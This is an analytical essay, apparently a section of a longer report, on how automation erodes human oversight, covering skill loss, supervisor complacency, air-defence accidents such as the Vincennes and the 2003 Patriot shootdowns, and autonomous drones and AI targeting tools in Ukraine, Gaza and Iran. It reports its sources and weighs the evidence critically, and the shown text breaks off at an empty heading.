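People may not notice that they have lost control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target and were not told that a computer was removing a set share of their error. After each trial, they rated how far the cursor had been under their control. They felt more in control as the computer helped more, and this feeling began to decline only when it removed more than 90% of the error.

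An earlier flight simulator study described by Ueda and colleagues found that participants felt less in control as the computer took over more steps. Those participants handed whole steps to the computer, whereas the joystick users kept moving their hands throughout. Keeping a supervisor's hands busy may therefore do more to preserve the feeling of control than actual control.

Tsamados and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who take little part in each task lose skill, miss warning signs and become complacent, so they lose track of the system even more often. Managers then see supervisors intervene badly and conclude that they need more automation.

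### Loss of skill

Bainbridge explained that expert operators can lose their skill through lack of practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes it swing around the target. Experienced operators who have only watched for months lose their timing and may do the same. If they do, they can't tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge also reported a concern that plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them manually, which the next generation would never acquire.

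Bainbridge argued this from psychology and did not measure the loss. Vu, Haase and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how people interact with automation in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), and included skill decay among automation's main effects on people. But they caution that research inspired by plane crashes and nuclear accidents may not apply to office work.

A more direct measurement comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into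 cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Including AI-assisted examinations, the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, a habit they could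 presumably break faster than they could relearn a skill.

An experiment on programmers tested Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and gave a randomly chosen half of the group an AI assistant. The programmers with AI finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of AI programmers needs most.

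Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. However, it concerns skills that people failed to gain rather than skills they lost, and it covers a single session, so it doesn't show whether the slower learners would have caught up. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better in the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose this approach themselves and may already have been keener to learn.

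### When a better machine lets more errors through

These losses could in principle cancel out the benefit of a better machine, because the number of errors that reach the outside world depends on both the machine and its supervisor.

errors that get through = machine error rate × share the supervisor misses

Suppose a machine makes errors in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches 80% of them, leaving uncorrected errors in 0.4% of cases. Engineers then halve the machine's error rate to 1%, but the supervisor grows complacent and catches only 40% of the errors. Uncorrected errors rise to 0.6% of cases, even though the machine has improved.

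For this to happen, the share of errors the supervisor misses must grow by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. The following table shows the catch rate below which an improved machine would do worse than the original one.

| Machine error rate | Catch rate needed to match the original result |
|---|---|
| 2% (original) | 80% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.8% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.4% | 0% |

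If the machine's error rate is below 0.4%, fewer errors get through than in the original arrangement, even if the supervisor catches none. Small improvements to a machine with an excellent supervisor are the riskiest. If the supervisor had originally caught 95% of errors, halving the machine's error rate would let more errors through if the catch rate fell below 90%.

Experiments show that catch rates can fall this far. In the 1993 flight simulation, people missed 18% of faults when the machine's reliability varied and 67% when it was constant. A difference that large would cancel out up to a 3.7-fold improvement in the machine. But the machines with constant reliability were no better on average than the variable ones. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy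 varies.

A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues isolated the effect of rarity. People searched for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The miss rate rose about fourfold while tools became fifty times rarer, so the share of all pictures with a missed tool fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. If supervisors of machines respond in the same way, machines that make fewer errors will usually still give better results. But supervisors could also lose skill over the years and catch a still smaller share of errors, an effect that laboratory sessions are too short to show.

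The catch rate can also fall without any change in the supervisor. Suppose half of the original machine's errors were obvious and the supervisor caught them all, while the other half were subtle and the supervisor caught 60%. If engineers eliminate only the obvious errors, the error rate halves to 1%, but 0.4% of cases still end in an uncorrected error. The customers gain nothing, and even slight complacency makes them worse off. An organisation can check for this by planting known errors and counting how many its supervisors find, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans.

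### Which remedies work

Warning people about automation bias does little, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, but letting them experience failures seems to help. In the 2008 plant simulation, participants who experienced rare computer failures during training later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but this did not always stop them from following wrong advice. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often in normal operation, since operators would then stop trusting it. She also dismissed the old practice of making operators write down readings to keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

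To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. Simulators can teach general strategies, but nobody can program them with unforeseen faults. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. If lost skill was the cause, short periods of manual work in each shift may not be enough to prevent it.

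Evidence is mixed on whether explaining an automated system helps people supervise it. Vu and colleagues cite a study of a nuclear power plant in which operators supervised better when they could see which automatic components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. According to slides hosted by NASA, such transparency can reduce the effects of a failure while keeping the benefits of automation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of an AI's advice made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs prompted users to verify the advice independently. Verification takes time, though, and automation saves no time if the supervisor repeats all of the machine's work. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators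 still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

Automating the analysis but leaving the decision to a person has better support, as the research cited by Følstad and colleagues suggested. Six of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis tested what happens when the machine also chooses the action. Routine performance improved (a correlation of +0.68), but performance after a breakdown got much worse (−0.90). A likely reason for the decline is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose the action themselves. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not.

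Young and Stanton would go further and avoid partial automation of any task that people control consciously. They want people to stay in charge until a machine can do the whole job with perfect reliability, and then to hand it over in one step. Until then, they would use the sensors that automation relies on to inform people instead. For example, a car that can measure the distance to the vehicle in front could warn its driver about it rather than control the speed.

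Young and Stanton acknowledge that imperfect automation may still cause fewer accidents than human drivers do. They cite estimates that cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but argue that better information for drivers could provide much of the benefit without the loss of attention. But engineers need evidence that a machine is ready to work without supervision, and they usually get it from a period of supervised use, the stage Young and Stanton want to skip.

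*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument, suggesting that remedies such as training, procedures and design can all worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already given the example of companies that train operators to follow written procedures but keep them in the control room to provide the intelligence that procedures lack.

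Sometimes it is safer for a supervisor not to step in. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual requires pilots to stay out of the loop but watch closely. During the launch, safety depends on the engineers who tested the software and the crew who decided that the aircraft was fit to fly.

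## How short warning times automated air defence

Air defence is the longest-running case of machines taking over decisions in a weapon. Navies let weapons fire without a human decision when a missile could arrive before the crew can respond. During the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked aircraft by hand, although their Mark 14 gunsight calculated how far ahead to aim. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then shortened warning times. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and around 1980 the US Navy introduced Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles just before they reach a ship. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems and cited an estimate that 89 countries operate such systems.

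### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object and a computer calculates its speed and path, which together form a "track". The computer then classifies the track by comparing it with stored descriptions of missiles and aircraft and with the routes that friendly flights should be using. It may also send a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, since its equipment may be broken.

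If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by which to shoot at first. The system then fires, and its sensors show whether the target is still flying. Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis (the US Navy's system for defending ships at longer range) all automate most of this work. What the crew does depends mainly on the system's operating mode.

| System | When the crew must approve | In automatic mode |
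|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The gun finds and tracks targets, and the crew authorises firing | The gun performs every step, including the check for a hit, and the crew can stop it |
| Aegis | The system tracks and ranks targets, and the crew permits firing | The system can go from detection to firing by itself |
| Patriot | The system classifies and ranks targets, and the crew decides whether to fire | Once the crew has set it to "ready", the system can fire without further action |

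Armed forces don't always use the automation they have. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human had to authorise even Phalanx to fire. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, says the Navy normally sets Aegis to wait for an operator's permission in peacetime. Montgomery considers this dangerous in places such as the South China Sea, where a peacetime patrol could come under attack without warning.

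### How many seconds remain for judgement

If a ship's radar is 12 metres above the sea and a missile is flying at 3 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 21 kilometres away. At 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile would reach the ship about 30 seconds later.

The crew cannot spend all 30 seconds deciding. Suppose they want to hit the missile at least 3.5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second. Suppose also that the computer needs 6 seconds to track and classify the missile, and that reporting to the responsible officer and passing back the order take another 4 seconds.

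| Use of time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 30 |
| Missile's last 3.5 km, when it is too close | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight | −3.5 |
| Tracking and classification | −6 |
| Communication | −4 |
| **Left for human judgement** | **11.5** |

If the officer uses all 11.5 seconds, the ship gets only one shot. To leave time for a second shot, including 2.5 seconds to see whether the first has missed, the ship must launch the first interceptor within 11.3 seconds of detection. Tracking and communication take 10 of those seconds, so the officer has 1.3 seconds to think.

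A missile twice as fast would arrive in 15 seconds, but the steps other than the decision would take 16, leaving no time for judgement even with a single shot. If a radar aircraft spotted the original missile at 42 kilometres, the officer would have 30 more seconds to decide. Short warning times therefore don't make automatic firing inevitable, although better sensors cost money and a ship may have to fight without them.

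Bode and Watts report that several short-range systems take only about six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode. They doubt that anyone could deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in that time. But this figure measures how quickly the machine can act. A crew in manual mode could take longer if the missile were still far enough away. In automatic mode, a crew that wants to stop the shot has to do so before the machine is ready to fire, even when it would be safe to wait.

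### Iran Air Flight 655

Crews in two well-documented accidents had much more time than this and still shot down the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, equipped with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

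The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. The crew's understanding of the situation nevertheless differed greatly from that data.

| | What the evidence showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
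| Identification | Not sending the military code | Sending a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide | Suspiciously far from the corridor's centre line |

The mistaken identification probably came from a device that an operator had to move by hand to follow each aircraft. The operator had left it pointing at the Bandar Abbas area, where it may have picked up another aircraft's signal. One officer suggested the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

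The investigators could not explain the altitude error, but Bode and Watts describe one possible cause. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found the descending American aircraft instead of the airliner.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and argued that these errors probably did not decide the outcome, because the captain had less than five minutes, the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, and it did not answer repeated warnings. Even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated it as "unidentified assumed hostile". But Crowe was not a detached judge, since his own early statements had been wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times'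 *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, and the investigation contradicted both claims.

The decision of a nearby frigate's captain also counts against Crowe's view. The USS *Sides* did not have Aegis but received the same radar data through a link, and its captain held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. He was under less pressure, since the *Sides* was not fighting the gunboats, but his decision shows that a person could reach the right conclusion from the available data.

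If the crew of the *Vincennes* had relied more on Aegis, they would have had the correct altitude. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so letting it decide whether to fire would not have revealed that this one was an airliner. Crowe's more modest proposal was for the main display to state whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest.

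### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers in Patriot air defence systems misidentified friendly aircraft, and people failed to correct the errors. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

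The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the first shootdown to a chain of faults. One was that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, when they should have covered only those that Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. But narrower criteria may exclude a real missile that flies slightly differently from expected.

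IFF should have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what was happening elsewhere in the sky.

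The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training decided to fire. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training did not concentrate on spotting false alarms. Bode and Watts add that the US Army had reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War because it was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode.

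The downing of the F/A-18 may have been more fully automated than that of the Tornado. The battery's computer apparently classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Bode and Watts report that the US used Patriot in automatic mode against such missiles during the war. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. Having a human in the loop did not prevent that accident, because nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

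The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft had no common picture of the sky. Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in which it was used.

The Board still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and almost certainly stopped all of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same 30 days, and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 missions. Because real missiles were so rare, those two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 targets. If there had been 900 missiles and the same two errors, only 0.2% of its targets would have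 been friendly. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on how often real attacks occur as well as on the quality of the software.

The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had long worked on Patriot, complained that this effectively removed the system from combat, since a ballistic missile might arrive before the crew received permission to fire.

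### Whether a formal human role became normal

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence have lowered expectations of what a human operator should do. Each upgrade automated a little more of the work, until operators who had once controlled the weapons mainly monitored them. They now have the small but extremely difficult job of recognising within seconds when a complex system is wrong. No government announced that this role was enough, but Bode and Watts believe that armed forces created an unspoken norm by continuing to use the systems.

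Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire, but it has never defined the phrase. Hawley thinks the military can meet this requirement with little more than someone sitting at the controls. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but they have concentrated on future technology. Bode and Watts fear that existing practice will undermine any agreement on meaningful human control, the disputed standard that human judgement must shape each use of force in substance as well as form. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged the British Parliament to acknowledge that weapons with automated and autonomous functions are already widely used.

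Bode and Watts's argument is strongest on what operators understand. They say meaningful control requires operators to know how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine's choices. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked at least an understanding of the wider situation. Lack of time mattered less than the six-second figures suggest, since the crew had a minute and the captain of the *Vincennes* had several.

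The claim about a norm is harder to establish. Bode and Watts studied accidents closely, but accidents show how operators fail, not how often they succeed. A government's silence also doesn't prove that it has accepted a merely formal human role, because it may believe that limits on where and when crews use a weapon provide enough control. The stricter rules for Patriot after 2003 show that armed forces sometimes return decisions to people, even when this puts them at a military disadvantage.

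### Why most states accept these weapons

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has defended Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. In a 2020 document quoted by Bode and Watts, it argued that these systems operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly hold that milder forms of human control may be enough for some defensive systems. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a human in the loop can make a ship's self-defence less effective.

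This reply is convincing for a gun that shoots at supersonic missiles just above the waves. Almost nothing harmless flies that low and fast, and if the gun fires at a false target, it may waste only ammunition. The reply is less convincing for longer-range systems that share the sky with airliners and friendly aircraft, as both accidents showed. Some short-range systems can also fire at targets other than missiles. Later versions of Phalanx can fire at small boats, and an upgraded Russian naval gun, the AK-630M-2, can fire at exposed troops on shore.

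Whether automatic air defence is acceptable depends on how it is used as much as on its technology. The target should be easy to distinguish from anything civilian or friendly. The crew should know what else is likely to enter the area, keep the automatic mode on only while the threat lasts, and be able to stop the weapon quickly. Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that stopping it quickly matters because the damage a malfunctioning weapon can do depends on both how dangerous its task is and how long it takes someone to correct it.

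Most of these conditions weaken or disappear when engineers put the same functions on a weapon that travels away from its crew. A loitering munition may fly into an area whose inhabitants and traffic nobody has checked. Its target trucks can look like civilian trucks, and jamming can prevent an operator from stopping the attack. The main justification for automatic firing often disappears as well. A ship has to respond to an incoming missile within seconds, but a munition that can circle for half an hour can usually wait for a human decision if its radio link works.

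## How drones and targeting software reduced the human part in attacks

Enemies try to break the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the pilot's commands and the drone's video no longer get through. In Ukraine, where both armies rely heavily on jamming, designers have responded with drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Far from the front, software proposes targets faster than a few officers can examine them, which also leaves less time for human judgement.

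### From remote piloting to searching an area

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it into the target. The radio link often breaks just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and gets close to the jammers that protect the target. Engineers have therefore automated the pilot's work piece by piece.

| Step | What a person chooses | What the drone does alone |
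|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | The route, the target and the moment of impact | Keeps itself stable |
| Automatic navigation | The target, and whether to attack it | Finds its way by comparing the ground with stored images |
| Lock-on | A particular target, by marking it on the screen | Follows that target and steers into it |
| Selection at a site | A place, such as a fuel depot | Picks the object to hit there |
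| Area search | An area and a category, such as trucks | Finds, picks and attacks a target |

A pilot who locks a drone onto a truck has seen that truck and decided to destroy it, even if the link then fails. If an operator instead sends a drone to search for trucks and attack them, the operator does not choose the particular target and has seen none of the trucks the drone might hit.

The time between the last human decision and the impact also grows. If a pilot locks on to a truck from 400 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it is on its own for 20 seconds. A drone that flies 6 kilometres to an area at the same speed and then searches for ten minutes is on its own for 15 minutes. In that time, soldiers could leave the area and a family could arrive.

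The technical difference between lock-on and search can be small. A simple tracker follows a patch of the picture and loses a truck when smoke hides it. To find the truck again, the software has to recognise trucks, which means it can also look for trucks that no pilot has marked. But according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of New York Times reporting, both sides in Ukraine had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen.

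Israel's Harpy reached the last step decades earlier, skipping the others. Radar crews can often escape an ordinary radar-homing missile by switching off their radar, but the Harpy can circle until a radar comes back on. Nobody knows in advance which radar will transmit next or from where, so the operator chooses an area, and the Harpy attacks a source whose signal matches a radar type on its stored list. Newer weapons don't always leave people with less to decide. A later Israeli munition, the Harop, added a camera through which an operator can choose the target and call off the attack.

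A soldier or a truck is much harder to identify than a radar signal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that software trained on examples, unlike older weapons that follow fixed rules, can fail without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. Its example is a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape there looks different.

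The group considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that depends on its pilot becomes useless when the link fails. It adds that nobody can stop an autonomous drone's mistake while the link is down. Armies can also get around jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the pilot see and steer until impact.

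### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. According to SOFX, a military news site, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a set area near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then entered what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software looked for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) adds that the drones had no link to anyone, so nobody watched the attack. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

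This account relies on the manufacturer's claims. The later flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what the software had recognised, whether it had attacked anything else, or whether another weapon had killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits AI from controlling the final stage of an attack.

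Kokhanovskyy sells drones and is developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a reason to advertise. Admitting to a breach of the government's rules would be a strange way to do that. But other officials at the same press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, and a story about a successful test could help the case for loosening them.

The test may not have been very successful. Kokhanovskyy described it as a one-off, and one academic told *New Scientist* that it must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better. Ten drones seem like a lot for two soldiers and a truck, although nobody outside the project knows how many targets were in the area.

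These may not have been the first such deaths. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link, but did not establish that they had killed anyone on their own.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

In the second case, which left wreckage, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One of the drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times, citing Ukrainian investigators, military officials and drone experts, reported in August that this drone had been fully autonomous.

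The newspaper's reporters saw the remains of two Russian drones of the same kind and photographed a small computer inside each, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. As Meduza points out, their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence about that drone comes through Ukrainian officials, who said that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. They also said that the computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for recognising targets.

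The missing antenna indicates that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. It doesn't show that the drone chose its own target, because a drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. The camera and computer might have served only for navigation. The claim that the drone selected a target therefore depends mostly on the code, which outsiders know only from the Ukrainian examiners' description.

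According to The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, the investigators believe that an operator sent the drone to that gas station and that its software was searching for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. If so, the cause was poor flying, not software that mistook people for tanks, and a pilot with working video might have steered the drone clear of the building.

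In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim", which makes legal responsibility harder to assign. But the operators also chose the gas station, so the drone had far less to decide than the quadcopters near Bakhmut, which reportedly searched a whole area. Better software would not have corrected their decision to attack a place where civilians buy fuel.

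Ukraine has gone further towards autonomous weapons than its official position suggests. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, though Meduza knew of no deaths from attacks by these systems. Such weapons were not yet in widespread use in November 2026, according to *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News. The analysts it quotes worried at least as much about software that proposes targets to people, which armies already use on a large scale.

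### Lavender

Targeting software proposes targets or attacks to a person who formally decides. It appeals to air forces because they can run out of known targets long before they run out of bombs.

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used a tool called Lavender that scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Much of the technical detail comes from a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch believes the tool presented was Lavender or one closely related to it. Analysts supply data on people they already suspect and unlabelled data on everyone else. The software finds features the suspects have in common, then looks for other people who share them.

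A 2021 book by the unit's commander mentions features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. War makes some of these features much less informative, because a family that keeps having to flee changes its address each time and may lose a phone on the way.

Officers reportedly set the score above which the military may treat someone as a target. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 95% of them are militants, while another 10,000 score between 80 and 90 and only 70% are. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 doubles the list but increases the number of people wrongly on it sevenfold, from 500 to 3,500. Officers who need more targets still have a reason to lower the threshold. An intelligence officer quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet said superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more targets.

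The most detailed allegations come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine for an investigation published in April 2024. Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, reports that Lavender's list at one point contained as many as 37,000 people. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer described being a "rubber stamp" who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, before authorising a bombing.

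The officers also said that the military had checked a random sample and found Lavender to be 90% accurate. This presumably means that about 90% of the marked people in the sample were militants. It can't mean that Lavender classified 90% of Gaza's more than two million residents correctly, because errors about the other tenth would have put far more than 37,000 civilians on the list. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check that the target was male would have removed only the women among them.

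How long people could spend reviewing each of 37,000 names would have depended on how many analysts the military assigned and how soon it wanted to strike. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", but at 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the list in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts.

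The military disputes much of this. Its reply, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. The military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It also says that analysts must independently verify each target, that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and that it has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

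The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, whose speaker described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The statement about verification is harder to test because it sets out what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

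Other Israeli tools include the Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks a marked person's mobile phone and alerts operators when the person enters a particular place, reportedly often a family home. Human Rights Watch considers phone tracking too inaccurate for this purpose, partly because people in a war zone often change phones or numbers. An officer who approves such a strike relies on software for the target's identity and location, much as the Patriot crew relied on its computer in 2003.

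### Maven

The American Maven Smart System proposes both targets and ways to attack them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the system after years of development by the software company Palantir. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Users can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

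Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone gives the order to strike. During the war that began in February 2026, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One analyst quoted by Gulf News put the figure as high as 1,000 on some days. At 20 minutes each, careful review of 1,000 targets would occupy about 42 officers for a full eight-hour day. The daily totals don't show how long each review took, because many officers can work at once.

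On the first day of the war, an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and according to a preliminary military assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare reports that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that it remains unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. The two explanations are compatible, because a reviewer who checks a target against the same outdated map the software used will not catch the error.

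Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made attacks more accurate, a benefit that defenders claim for such systems. He recounts the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this. If he was right, Maven did what it was built to do by spotting the vehicle, and the commander wrongly concluded that it was hostile. Civilian deaths rose after Maven's introduction, but this doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise, since the fighting may also have changed in other ways.

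Maven is now in routine use. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. All regional commands use it, and the Marine Corps began to widen access in October. According to Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This makes work easier but leaves officers with fewer separate systems for checking what Maven shows them.

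### Drift or deliberate choice

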